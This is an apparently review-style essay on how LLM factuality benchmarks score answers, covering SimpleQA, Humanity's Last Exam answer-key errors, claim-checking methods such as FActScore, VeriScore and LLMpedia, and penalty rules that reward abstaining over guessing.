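The free-answer form avoids this problem, but its scores depend on the judge. In *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026), two newer models re-marked 1,634 answers that a Llama model had already marked for truthfulness. One agreed with the original marks on 85.0% of the answers and the other on 67.1%, and the two agreed with each other on 73.9%. These disagreement rates are much higher than the 2–6% that Lin and colleagues estimated, so a difference of a few points between models scored by different judges is little evidence that one is more truthful.

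### Questions with only one answer

SimpleQA, a benchmark from OpenAI, tries to avoid incomplete answer keys by using only questions with one right answer. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) asked hired trainers for questions with a "single, indisputable answer" that would not change over time. For example, a question about where Barack and Michelle Obama met had to specify "which city" or "which company", since both "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would otherwise be right. A second trainer answered each question without seeing the first trainer's answer, and the question stayed only if the two agreed and their sources came from at least two websites. At least one of four answers from OpenAI models also had to be wrong. This left 4,326 questions.

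Treating any answer outside the key as false is a local closed-world assumption. It is sound if the question has exactly one right answer, as a question about someone's birthplace does, and the key contains that answer.

A language model gives each response one of three grades:

- **Correct:** the response contains the reference answer and does not contradict it.
- **Incorrect:** the response contradicts the reference answer, even if it hedges.
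- **Not attempted:** the response neither gives the full reference answer nor contradicts it.

The third grade is mainly for abstentions, but it also covers some claims that the key leaves open. In one example from the instructions to a later version of the grader, the key gives a paper's citation count as about 120,000. The reply "more than 50k" counts as not attempted because it neither confirms nor contradicts that figure.

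To estimate how often the key was wrong, Wei and colleagues had a third trainer answer 1,000 of the questions. The grader marked 56 of these answers wrong. The researchers checked those 56 by hand and attributed 15 to mistakes by the grader, 13 to mistakes by the trainer, and 28 to problems with the questions or the key, which suggests that about 3% of the benchmark's questions have such problems. Some questions had a second right answer. John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce, for instance, was on show at the Pacific National Exhibition in both 2014 and 2015.

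Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cut SimpleQA to 1,000 questions in *SimpleQA Verified*. Most of the cuts removed near-duplicates (119 of the original questions were about the founding of Colombian municipalities), balanced the topics, or dropped questions whose source websites restrict AI companies' use of their content. They then checked the remaining 1,218 questions for ambiguity and conflicting sources, corrected some answers, and removed 145 questions (12%).

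This does not necessarily contradict the earlier estimate of 3%. Haas and colleagues had preferred to keep questions that leading models got wrong. A model that gives the true answer to a question with a wrong key is marked wrong, so this selection tends to retain errors in the key.

They also gave numerical answers an acceptable range. In the original key, the number of UN Volunteers serving in 2019 was 8,282, and the grader rejected 8,333. The new key accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365. Removing the 145 questions and adding the ranges raised the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 54.0 to 58.4. Some ranges are generous. One question asks for the "exact number" of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018, but the new key accepts answers off by about 100,000.

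Under SimpleQA Verified's new instructions, the grader considers only the part of a response that answers the question and ignores the rest unless it contradicts the key. For example, a response that correctly names Barack Obama's children when asked to do so is graded correct even if it adds wrong dates of birth. The benchmark therefore takes a closed-world approach to the answer itself but does not score additional claims.

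### What the filters leave out

Newer short-answer benchmarks use similar filters. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) introduces a test whose questions must be answerable and unambiguous, with exactly one right answer that doesn't change over time. For one test in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), Wikipedia must support every answer.

These rules make the closed-world assumption nearly true, and they are reasonable for testing whether a model can recall well-documented facts. But they exclude the cases where the assumption does the most harm. A question about Donna Strickland's birthplace could not have met the FACTS rule before she had a Wikipedia page, and one about Marie Curie's citizenship fails the single-answer rule. The rules also exclude questions on which good sources disagree.

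A SimpleQA score therefore doesn't measure how often a model is right about poorly documented things. Wei and colleagues also say it is an open question whether models that give accurate short answers write accurate long ones, which contain many claims that nobody has selected for being easy to check.

### Wrong answers in the key of Humanity's Last Exam

A reliable key is harder to produce when only a few people understand the questions. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 questions on subjects ranging from mathematics to classics, written by nearly 1,000 experts. The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI organized the project and describe it with the contributors in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). A question went to human reviewers only after several leading models had failed it. The reviewers had graduate degrees in the relevant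 fields, but the organizers did not expect them to verify each solution in full.

Keeping only questions that models fail can greatly increase the share of wrong keys. Suppose that experts submit 1,000 questions, 30 of which have a wrong key, and that models correctly answer 85% of the other 970. The filter removes those 825 or so and leaves about 145 sound questions. It probably keeps all 30 of the faulty ones, since neither a right answer nor an unrelated wrong one will match the key. The error rate has gone from 3% to about 17% before any human review. (These numbers are invented, but HLE's filter was similarly strict. It passed about 13,000 questions from more than 70,000 attempts.)

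Before releasing HLE, its makers had students from leading US universities work through two samples of 200 questions. Auditors, organizers and the question writers discussed each suspected error until they agreed. The makers removed or revised questions with the kinds of problem found in the first round. After the second round, they estimated that experts disagreed with the key on 15.4% of the public questions. After the release, they offered rewards for error reports and removed questions that were easy to answer with a web search.

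A separate review of biology, chemistry and health questions found disagreement on about 18% of them. Counting a question as disputed when only one reviewer dissented would have raised the figure to 25%, close to what an earlier critique of HLE had found. HLE's makers defend the lower figure by arguing that a single reviewer can miss something important, such as a decades-old paper that confirms the answer.

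They also point out that some questions draw on the contributors' own experiments, which reviewers may not be able to confirm from published work. A reviewer who calls such an answer wrong because no paper supports it makes the closed-world assumption about the scientific literature. However, an answer that outsiders can't check is a weak basis for marking a model wrong. The model that grades HLE can't resolve these cases, because it is instructed to compare the response with the key and not to argue for any other answer.

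If every disputed key were wrong, a model that gave the true answer to every question would score about 85%. This limit hardly mattered when the best model in the article, GPT-5, scored 25.3%, but it matters more as models improve. The makers have announced HLE-Rolling, a regularly updated version for researchers to switch to when scores approach the limit set by errors in the key.

### Questions with no knowable answer

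Benchmarks of unanswerable questions, where the right response is to abstain, usually count any definite answer as an error. The justification for this depends on why the question can't be answered.

If a question is about something that doesn't exist, any description of it is false. HalluLens tests this with questions about invented names. In one example, a user asks about a made-up Hong Kong bookstore called Storyhouse, and the model generates praise for its unique collection of novels. No source contradicts the answer, but the designers can mark it false because they know that the store doesn't exist. The closed-world assumption is safe here as long as the designers haven't accidentally picked the name of something real.

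A guess about the future or an unsolved problem could turn out to be true. Someone who names the winner of the 2032 election today might be right, so a benchmark that penalizes the answer is penalizing the lack of evidence for it. Bang and colleagues draw a similar distinction by defining a hallucination as a statement inconsistent with the model's training data or with the text it has been given, so a hallucination can be true.

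AbstentionBench (Kirichenko and colleagues, 2025) evaluates abstention across many datasets. According to its subtitle, reasoning LLMs, which work through a problem before they answer, "fail on unanswerable questions". The Evidence Sufficiency Benchmark (Zhang and Wu, 2026) grades the evidence supplied with a question on five levels and reports that models answer too readily when the evidence conflicts. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) notes that earlier evaluations like these give each question one score, although a model may have good grounds for answering only part of it.

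### Questions that the material partly covers

Mohammadi's study, a small pilot from November 2026, scores each part of a question separately. A model receives reference material and a three-part question, such as whether an overseas degree qualifies someone for a course, what English test score they need, and whether an average of 70% is enough. The material covers one, two or all three parts. Two small models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B, answered each of the 30 cases five times.

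The model should answer the parts of a question that the material covers, add nothing to those answers, and make no claim about the other parts. An added claim counts against the model even when it is true. Mohammadi's reason is that readers can't tell which sentences came from the material, and in areas such as immigration advice, a confident figure from the model's memory may be out of date.

The table shows how often the models made unsupported claims. In the "told" rows, the prompt included an extra sentence telling the model to answer only from the material and to say when the material did not cover something. Two judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, scored the same responses.

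| Model and prompt | Claims on uncovered parts (Haiku / Sonnet as judge) | Added claims on covered parts (Haiku / Sonnet as judge) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, not told | 71% / 85% | 25% / 56% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, not told | 90% / 93% | 26% / 41% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, told | 0% / 2% | 2% / 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, told | 6% / 9% | 8% / 19% |

Nobody checked whether the unsupported claims were true, so these figures are not rates of falsehood. It also seems harsh to call the claims errors in the first two rows, where the prompt supplied the material but didn't restrict the models to it. Mohammadi accepts that those rows show what the models do by default, not that they are unable to avoid unsupported claims.

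With the extra sentence, most of the remaining failures were answers that made the material sound stronger than it was. For example, the material said that many job sites prohibit bots, and a model answered "No" without qualification when asked whether the user could use one. These cases were hard to judge. In the last round of checks, Mohammadi's verdicts matched Haiku's on 20 of 30 parts and Sonnet's on 22. The choice of judge also affected the comparison between models. Without the extra sentence, Claude Haiku 4.5 handled 10 percentage points more of the parts correctly than Llama when Haiku was the judge, but the two models showed no clear difference when Sonnet was the judge.

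Mohammadi also tried RAGAS, a standard metric that measures the share of a response's statements that the supplied text supports. It gave less than full marks to all 20 responses tested, including five that Mohammadi considered faultless. One reason was that it counted "I don't have that information" as an unsupported statement, so a model could lose points for correctly abstaining.

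## How are long answers scored when no source confirms or denies a claim?

A long answer, such as a biography or a research report, can contain dozens of claims. Most methods for scoring such answers follow three steps. A language model splits the answer into short claims, each stating one fact. A program then searches Wikipedia or the web for evidence about each claim. Finally, another language model judges whether the evidence supports the claim.

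The usual score is factual precision, the share of claims that the evidence supports, and it depends heavily on whether unverified claims are counted in the denominator. Suppose a model writes a biography with ten claims, and the evidence supports seven, contradicts one and does not address the other two. Factual precision is 7/10, or 70%, if the unverified claims are counted, and 7/8, or 87.5%, if they are left out.

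### Methods that count unverified claims as errors

The best-known of these methods is FActScore, which checks claims against Wikipedia and has two verdicts, supported and not supported. *FActScore* (2023) defines the score of an answer y as

f(y) = (claims in y that the source supports) / (all claims in y).

A model's score is the average of f(y) over the prompts it answers. The two unverified claims in the biography count as not supported, so the biography scores 70%.

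The score measures the share of claims that the source supports. Readers make the closed-world assumption only if they take a score of 70% to mean that 30% of the claims are false. *OpenFActScore* (2025) lists three assumptions behind the method: whether the source supports a claim is beyond dispute, all claims matter equally, and the facts in the source do not conflict or overlap. Reading the score as an accuracy rate requires a fourth assumption, that the source is complete.

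The score also leaves out prompts that the model declines to answer and does not penalize short answers. As *FActScore* acknowledges, a model can therefore raise its score by abstaining often or writing fewer facts. A biography that gave only a famous person's nationality would probably score 100%.

SAFE, a method from 2024, replaces Wikipedia with repeated Google searches. It also excludes claims that its judge labels irrelevant to the question. Precision is S/(S + N), where S is the number of supported claims and N is the number of relevant claims that are not supported. A wider search should leave fewer claims unverified, but SAFE still counts the remaining ones as unsupported, as FActScore does.

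Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) objected in *VERISCORE* that both methods assume every claim can be checked. Their own method, VeriScore, extracts only "verifiable" claims, which *VeriFastScore* (2025) explains describe a single event or state and should be checkable against reliable sources. A claim can be verifiable in this sense even if a search finds no evidence about it. VeriScore would ignore the opinion that Donna Strickland's lectures were inspiring, but it would keep the claim that she was born in Guelph and count it against the model if the search found nothing about her birthplace.

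VeriScore also penalizes short answers. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses it as its main measure and gives the calculation, which combines precision P with a recall term R:

P = S / (all extracted claims),

R = S/K, up to a maximum of 1,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

K is the median number of supported claims in different models' answers to the same kind of prompt. If K is 14, the biography has a precision of 0.7, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.58.

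If the model deleted its two unverified claims, precision would rise to 0.875 and F1 to 0.64, while recall would stay the same because it counts only supported claims. Recall therefore does not reward keeping a true claim that the search cannot confirm, which matters when developers train models on such scores.

VeriScore's judge distinguishes claims that the evidence contradicts from claims for which the evidence is inconclusive, but the score treats both the same. VeriFastScore, which is faster because one model extracts and checks the claims together, uses only two labels from the start.

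EAVer, from Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *EAVer*, also has two labels. It groups related claims and searches only when it is not confident about a group. Zheng and colleagues were concerned that judges accept too much, so they report a false support rate:

FSR = (unsupported claims that the checker calls supported) / (all unsupported claims).

Qwen3-8B, a small model, accepted 89% of the unsupported claims in VeriFastScore's data when it had no special training or search tool. The EAVer version of Qwen3-8B accepted 42%.

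Because of the labels it depends on, the false support rate treats accepting a claim that a source contradicts the same as accepting a true claim for which the original search found nothing. VeriScore produced the labels in VeriFastScore's data, so a checker that accepted a claim because it found a better page than VeriScore did would be marked wrong. EAVer also judges some claims without searching, and a "supported" verdict on those may rest only on what the checking model learned in training.

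### How thoroughly the checker searches

The number of unverified claims depends on the checker as well as on the answer. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested several checkers on reports that AI research agents had written about specialist topics. They labelled each sentence as supported, inconclusive or contradictory. A sentence is inconclusive if no source contradicts any part of it but at least one part lacks support. For scoring, they merged the inconclusive and contradictory sentences into an "unsupported" class, following VeriScore.

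On a test set of 621 sentences, VeriScore correctly labeled only 37.0% of the supported sentences and SAFE 40.6%, while Huang and colleagues' own checker, DeepFact-Eval, correctly labeled 88.2%. All three ran on the same language model, GPT-4.1. The two older methods judge claims from short search extracts, and they often labeled a sentence unsupported simply because the search had failed. DeepFact-Eval looks up whole documents and generates follow-up questions about them.

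Two features of the test exaggerate the difference. First, VeriScore and SAFE judge single claims, but a sentence counted as supported only if all its relevant claims passed. A checker that recognized 75% of supported claims would therefore pass only about 42% of supported sentences with three claims. Second, DeepFact-Eval influenced the answer key, because human experts revised their labels after reading its verdicts. These features probably don't explain the whole gap of nearly 50 points. According to the published figures, about 59% of the sentences were supported, so a program that accepted every sentence would have been more accurate than VeriScore (52.5%) or SAFE (55.9%).

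People also miss evidence. Huang and colleagues used PhD students as expert checkers of reports in their own fields, and hid some sentences whose correct labels were already known among those to be checked. Working alone, the experts labelled 60.8% of these hidden sentences correctly. After three rounds of reviewing AI checkers' verdicts and evidence, they reached 90.9%.

### An encyclopedia written from memory

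*LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026) is the largest study to separate unverified claims from refuted ones. It had language models write encyclopedia articles entirely from memory, starting with one subject, the American engineer Vannevar Bush. For each subject, the model proposed section headings, wrote the article and marked the names that should link to other articles. The program then removed duplicates and generic terms such as "engineer", and the remaining names became the next subjects. OpenAI's gpt-5-mini wrote about a million articles, and two open models, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3, wrote about 120,000 each.

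A small model, gpt-4.1-nano, extracted up to ten claims to check from each article. The program then fetched the subject's Wikipedia page using only the subject's name, so that the article could not influence the choice of evidence. In a separate check, it fetched up to three pages about the subject from elsewhere on the web, mainly from 133 selected sites such as Britannica and those of government agencies.

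The judge had three verdicts: supported, refuted and insufficient. It was instructed never to treat the absence of evidence as a refutation. For example, the claim that the Bauhaus influenced a school's curriculum had to be judged "insufficient" if the page did not mention the Bauhaus. A claim was refuted only if the evidence contradicted it, such as by giving a different founding year. As a safeguard, the program also changed a "refuted" verdict to "insufficient" if the judge's explanation contained a phrase such as "does not mention". This affected 2.3% of the refuted verdicts.

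Writing S, R and U for the numbers of supported, refuted and unverified claims, Saeed and Razniewski calculate

precision = S / (S + R),

true rate = S / (S + R + U),

with false and unverified rates defined in the same way as the true rate. The table compares their treatment of unverified claims with that of the other methods.

| Method | Evidence | Verdict if the evidence does not address a claim | Precision of the ten-claim biography |
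|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | Wikipedia | Not supported | 70% |
| SAFE | Google Search | Not supported | 70% |
| VeriScore | Google Search | Inconclusive, but scored as unsupported | 70% |
| VeriFastScore | Web search | Unsupported | 70% |
| EAVer | Search or the checker's memory | Unsupported | 70% |
| LLMpedia | Wikipedia or selected websites | Insufficient, and left out of precision | 87.5% |

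### One set of verdicts, two error rates

Saeed and Razniewski randomly sampled 1,000 of gpt-5-mini's articles and found a Wikipedia page for 567 of their subjects. In the articles on those subjects, 68.4% of claims were supported, 30.5% were unverified and 1.2% were refuted.

If every unverified claim is false, the error rate is 30.5% + 1.2%, or about 32%. If the unverified claims drop out, precision is 68.4/(68.4 + 1.2), or about 98%, and the error rate is about 2%. The closed-world error rate is therefore some 18 times the other, although both come from the same verdicts. (The published precision is 97.1% because Saeed and Razniewski calculate it for each article and then average. An article with one supported claim, one refuted claim and eight unverified ones has a precision of 50%, and counts as much as an article with ten supported claims.)

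They also sampled articles by their distance from Vannevar Bush, measured in links.

| Links from the start | Articles checked | Supported | Unverified | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 94.0% | 4.0% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 184 | 84.6% | 14.4% | 1.1% |
| 3 | 168 | 80.3% | 19.1% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 134 | 72.6% | 26.0% | 1.4% |
| 5 | 111 | 69.0% | 29.8% | 1.2% |
| 6 | 102 | 56.0% | 43.0% | 1.0% |

Support falls from 94% to 56%, while the refuted share never exceeds 2%. The first row is based on only ten articles, but the trend continues through the larger samples. Saeed and Razniewski conclude that support falls because the evidence omits facts that gpt-5-mini states correctly, not because the model makes more false statements about obscure subjects.

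### Missing evidence or false claims?

Some of the gap is certainly due to missing evidence. The Wikipedia check used only the subject's own page, so it could not confirm a fact recorded on a different one. Even the article on Vannevar Bush, a well-documented figure, had three unverified claims out of ten. In an example from *LLMPEDIA*, a companion paper about the project's website (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026), Wikipedia supported four of ten claims about the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics and left six unverified, but the selected websites supported five of those six.

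That is one example on a well-documented subject, and the low refuted share says little about the rest. Two quantities determine how many claims a reference settles. The confirmation rate, v, is the chance that it confirms a true claim, and the refutation rate, w, is the chance that it contradicts a false one. If p is the share of claims that are true and the judge makes no mistakes, then

supported share = p × v,

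refuted share = (1 − p) × w.

Six links from the start, the reference confirmed 56% of claims and contradicted 1%. These figures fit a model that is right 98% of the time, checked against a reference that confirms 57% of true claims and contradicts 57% of false ones. They fit equally well a model that is right 80% of the time, checked against a reference that confirms 70% of true claims and contradicts 5% of false ones.

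Dropping the unverified claims gives the correct share of true claims only if sources confirm true claims at the same rate as they deny false ones. The rate for false claims is probably lower, because sources rarely deny invented details such as prizes that never existed. The judge's instructions include an error category for things that don't exist, but under the rule about absent evidence, the judge could use it only if a source stated that the thing did not exist.

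The length of the articles may also have led the model to make things up. The instructions specified about 716 words by default, the average length of a Wikipedia article, whether the subject was famous or obscure. A short Wikipedia page cannot confirm ten claims, which supports Saeed and Razniewski's explanation. But a model that has to write 716 words about a subject it has little information about is also likely to invent claims. Both explanations predict more unverified claims further from the start.

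Comparing models separates the explanations better. Saeed and Razniewski sampled subjects that all three models had written about, so the available evidence was the same. Wikipedia supported 88.6% of gpt-5-mini's claims, 85.8% of DeepSeek's and 79.1% of Llama's. Refuted claims account for only about 3 points of the 9.5-point difference between gpt-5-mini and Llama, and unverified claims account for the rest. If those unverified claims were all true facts that Wikipedia lacks, Llama would have to state more such facts than gpt-5-mini while making more mistakes on facts that Wikipedia covers. Llama may have included less central details, but it seems more likely that it invented some of the unverified claims.

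The reported rates all exclude subjects with no usable evidence. In the random sample, 433 subjects had no Wikipedia page. The web search found usable pages for 311 of these, which supported 57.6% of the claims about them. Some of the other 122 subjects may not exist, since Saeed and Razniewski warn that a model can invent a subject and then write an article about it. If the claims about those 122 subjects counted as unverified, the supported share for subjects outside Wikipedia would fall to about 41%.

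The refuted share also seems to depend on the set-up. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers generated 5,000 articles with the same model and settings and checked 500 of them. The 5,000 articles must have been on subjects close to the starting one, because the main run had produced more than 40,000 subjects by the third link. Only 6.0% of the claims were unverified, but 4.5% were refuted, several times the share at two or three links in the main run. When the model did slightly more reasoning before it wrote, the refuted share rose to 8.2%. It is unclear why the two runs differed, but the difference suggests that 1.2% is not a dependable estimate of how often the model is wrong, even on well-documented subjects.

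The human check cannot settle the matter either. One person reviewed 99 of the judge's verdicts on Wikipedia evidence (33 supported, 33 unverified and 33 refuted) and agreed with 88% of them. After the review, the counts were 37 supported, 38 unverified and 24 refuted, so the refuted class changed most. The count of 24 contradicts the reported 81.8% agreement on refuted claims, which means that at least 27 of them stayed refuted.

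Sampling equal numbers of claims for each verdict can also hide errors that matter in the full results, because supported claims are far more common than refuted ones. If one of the 33 sampled supported claims should have been marked refuted, the same error rate across all the articles would add about 2 percentage points to the refuted share, more than doubling it. The reviewer saw the same evidence as the judge and decided only whether the verdict followed from it, so nobody investigated whether the unverified claims were true.

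Saeed and Razniewski treat the unverified claims as failures in one argument and as knowledge in another. They contrast the 68.4% with scores above 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and conclude that such tests overstate how reliable models are in long answers. That comparison counts unverified claims as failures, but if most of them are true, the model may be as reliable in long answers as on MMLU. Saeed and Razniewski also say that the gap is "a coverage problem, not a hallucination problem", which counts the same claims as knowledge. In their companion paper, they are more cautious and describe the unverified claims as "long-tail knowledge or plausible hallucination, the evidence cannot tell".

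The choice of measure affects the comparison between gpt-5-mini's articles and Grokipedia, xAI's AI-generated encyclopedia. On 1,000 heavily edited Wikipedia topics, gpt-5-mini's articles had a true rate of 86.0% and Grokipedia's had 79.1%, a lead of 6.9 points. When unverified claims are excluded, gpt-5-mini's precision was 98.6% and Grokipedia's was 97.3%, a lead of 1.3 points. gpt-5-mini leads on both measures, but most of its lead in true rate comes from claims that Wikipedia neither confirms nor contradicts.

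### Partial credit

A scorer can also give unverified claims partial credit. In *Nomad*, Jia, Kamboj and colleagues (2026) describe an AI system that explores document collections and writes reports with citations. They score each claim against the sources it cites.

| Verdict | Credit |
|---|---|
| A cited source fully supports the claim | 1.0 |
| A cited source partly supports it | 0.5 |
| The claim has no citation | 0.3 |
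| The program cannot retrieve any cited source | 0.25 |
| The program can read a cited source, but none supports the claim | 0.0 |

Jia and colleagues give some credit in the third and fourth cases because a missing citation or a broken link does not contradict the claim. But the last row gives a claim no credit even when its source is about something else and does not contradict it. The same claim would earn 0.3 if the writer removed the citation. This may be a sensible way to discourage misleading citations, but it makes the score a poor guide to how many claims are true.

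The credit for an unverified claim would be correct on average if it equaled the share of unverified claims that are true. Jia and colleagues do not estimate that share, and they use a different value, 0.1, when a separate test cannot retrieve the source of a number. Applying a credit of 0.25 to all the unverified claims in the random LLMpedia sample would give gpt-5-mini a score of 68.4 + 0.25 × 30.5, or 76%. The score would be 68% with a credit of 0 and 99% with a credit of 1, so the choice of credit can change it by up to 30.5 percentage points.

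GPTKB, a knowledge graph of 101 million triples that researchers extracted from a language model's memory, separates plausible triples from implausible ones. This distinction uses background knowledge, which a simple "unverified" label does not. For example, a claim that a medieval monk won an Olympic medal is almost certainly false, even if no source denies it. But language models are good at writing plausible text, so many of their invented claims would be classed as plausible.

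### "Not enough information" as an answer

Fact-checking datasets often include a third label like FEVER's "not enough info". SciFact, which pairs scientific claims with research abstracts, has one. AVeriTeC, which collects real-world claims that journalists have checked, has a label for insufficient evidence and another for conflicting evidence. In these datasets, a program earns credit for answering that the evidence is insufficient when that is the correct label.

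Researchers sometimes exclude claims labeled as having insufficient evidence. Huang and colleagues tested DeepFact-Eval on SciFact using only the 188 claim-abstract pairs in which the abstract supports or refutes the claim. The result shows how well the checker tells supported claims from refuted ones, but not whether it recognizes when evidence is insufficient.

*RealFactBench* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) treats "unknown" as an answer to minimize. It contains about 6,000 claims from fact-checking websites and older datasets, each labelled true or false. Models may answer "unknown", and the unknown rate is the share of claims on which they do. Yang, Dai and colleagues say that a high rate can indicate either caution or excessive caution, but their results tables mark lower rates as better. "Unknown" is never the correct label, because the researchers discarded claims that seemed impossible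 to check.

Answering "unknown" can still be right for a model that lacks the information. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, answered "unknown" on 7.5% of the claims from before 2024 and on 29.0% of the most recent claims, which its training data did not cover. On the recent claims, its verdicts matched the labels no better than random guesses. It should probably have answered "unknown" more often, but that would have made its unknown rate look worse.

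## Which scoring rules reward a model for saying it does not know?

A scoring rule rewards abstention only if a wrong answer scores lower than "I don't know". Most benchmarks give zero for both, so a model that guesses can gain points but never lose any. Test designers can change this by penalizing errors, and the size of the penalty determines how sure a model should be before it answers. If the answer key is complete and correct, a short calculation gives the required confidence.

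### The break-even confidence

Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × L.

Abstaining scores 0, so answering is better when p(1 + L) is greater than L, which means when p is above

t = L/(1 + L).

This t is the break-even confidence. The table lists it for four penalties, along with the expected score under each penalty for answers that are 60%, 80% and 95% likely to be right.

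| Penalty L | Break-even confidence t | 60% likely | 80% likely | 95% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

A model that is 80% likely to be right should answer if the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 or 3 and abstain if it is 9. With no penalty, a model should guess whenever it has any chance of being right.

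The rule is much older than language models. C. K. Chow published it in 1970, in work on recognition systems that can reject an input instead of classifying it. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, gives the general form for any three scores:

t = (score for abstaining − score for a wrong answer) / (score for a right answer − score for a wrong answer).

Two tests with the same break-even confidence t create the same incentive. For example, t is 75% both for a test that gives 75% credit for abstaining and nothing for an error, and for a test with a penalty of 3.

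The p in the formula is the real chance of being right, which may differ from the model's own estimate. If a model is 80% confident in answers that are right only 60% of the time, it will answer when L = 3 and lose 0.6 points per question on average, even though it applies the rule correctly. A poor score can therefore reflect missing knowledge, bad calibration or a failure to apply the rule.

### Why accuracy alone rewards guessing

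Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, prove that abstaining is never the best choice on a test that scores each response 1 or 0 and every abstention 0 (Observation 1). Whatever the model believes about the right answer, some response must be able to earn the point, and there are finitely many plausible responses, so at least one has a chance above zero of being right. Giving that response has a higher expected score than abstaining. For example, a model that knows nothing about someone's birthday can name any date and expect about 1/365 of a point.

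The proof assumes that only a definite answer can earn the point, so it does not apply to tests of unanswerable questions, where abstaining is the right response.

Kalai and colleagues also explain why models produce false guesses. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word of existing text, but some facts, such as ordinary people's birthdays, follow no pattern, so the model can't work out the ones it has not seen. In a simplified setting, they prove that a calibrated model's error rate on such facts is at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The result holds even if the training text contains no errors and includes abstentions. Later training can teach a model to abstain instead of guessing, but this tends to lower its accuracy, which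 developers use to choose between models.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviews ten evaluations from popular leaderboards and finds that nine of them, including GPQA, SWE-bench and HLE, give essentially no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, grades replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. Its instructions give 3 or 4 points to a reply that doesn't help the user, but 5 or 6 to a fair reply with factual errors, so it may also favor guessing. HLE reports calibration error as well as accuracy, but this does not discourage guessing, because a model that answered every question wrongly and stated 0% confidence each time would have no calibration error.

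The review mostly describes leaderboards as they stood in June 2025, one of which is no longer updated. It also leaves out less prominent tests that accept "I don't know" as a correct answer. It is still good evidence that the most prominent benchmarks rewarded guessing.

How a scoring rule treats "I don't know" can matter a lot, as Kalai and colleagues' tests of two OpenAI models on SimpleQA show. SimpleQA consists of short factual questions that each have one accepted answer.

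| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| No answer | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Score with L = 0 | 16.0 | 20.6 |
| Score with L = 1 | −4.8 | −56.2 |

o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, but it made almost four times as many errors. A penalty of more than about 0.08 points per error would put GPT-5-mini ahead.

GPT-5-mini had scored lower than o4-mini only because it abstained. When the prompt told both models to always give their best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%.

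Ravikumar applied penalties for wrong answers to older SimpleQA results for eight models. GPT-4o had the second-highest accuracy, at 38.2%, but came sixth with a penalty of 1, behind Claude 3 Haiku, which answered only about a quarter of the questions and got 5.1% of the full set right. With a penalty of 2, Claude 3 Sonnet came first with an accuracy of 5.7%, and o1-preview, the most accurate model, fell to fifth. All eight models had negative scores at both penalties, so a program that always replied "I don't know" would have scored higher than all of them.

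### Stating the rule in the question

A model can't adjust to a penalty it hasn't been told about. The harm an error does also depends on the situation. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the load limit of an elevator. A trivia question on its own doesn't indicate whether the examiner wants a best guess or only a nearly certain answer.

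They therefore propose "open rubrics", which state the scoring rule in the question. In one version, a wrong answer loses a point, so the model should abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be right. In another, only right answers count, so the model should guess. They recommend adding these instructions to existing benchmarks, because separate tests of hallucination rarely appear on the main leaderboards.

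An experiment in February 2026 tested whether open rubrics would encourage developers to adopt a method that reduces errors. The method was a simple consistency check, in which a model answers a question twice, judges whether the two answers agree, and abstains if they don't. Four models answered the SimpleQA questions with and without the check. Each cell of the table gives the mean score per question without the check, then with it.

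| Model | Rule not stated, L = 0 | Rule not stated, L = 1 | Rule stated, L = 0 | Rule stated, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

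The check lowered ordinary accuracy, shown in the first column, for every model. GPT-5's accuracy fell by 7 percentage points, but its wrong answers fell from about 44% to 14% of the questions. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check.

The check is useful mainly because of the penalty itself, rather than because the prompt states it. When L = 1, the check raised every model's score even if the prompt did not mention scoring. Stating the rule mainly improved the models' own decisions. Without the check, it raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. The small gains in the third column come from a different method, in which the prompt told the models never to abstain, so they chose the better of their two answers.

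Kalai and colleagues also tried penalties of 3 and 9. The models abstained more as the break-even confidence rose, but not often enough. Without the check, all four scored below zero at both penalties, so they would have done better by never answering.

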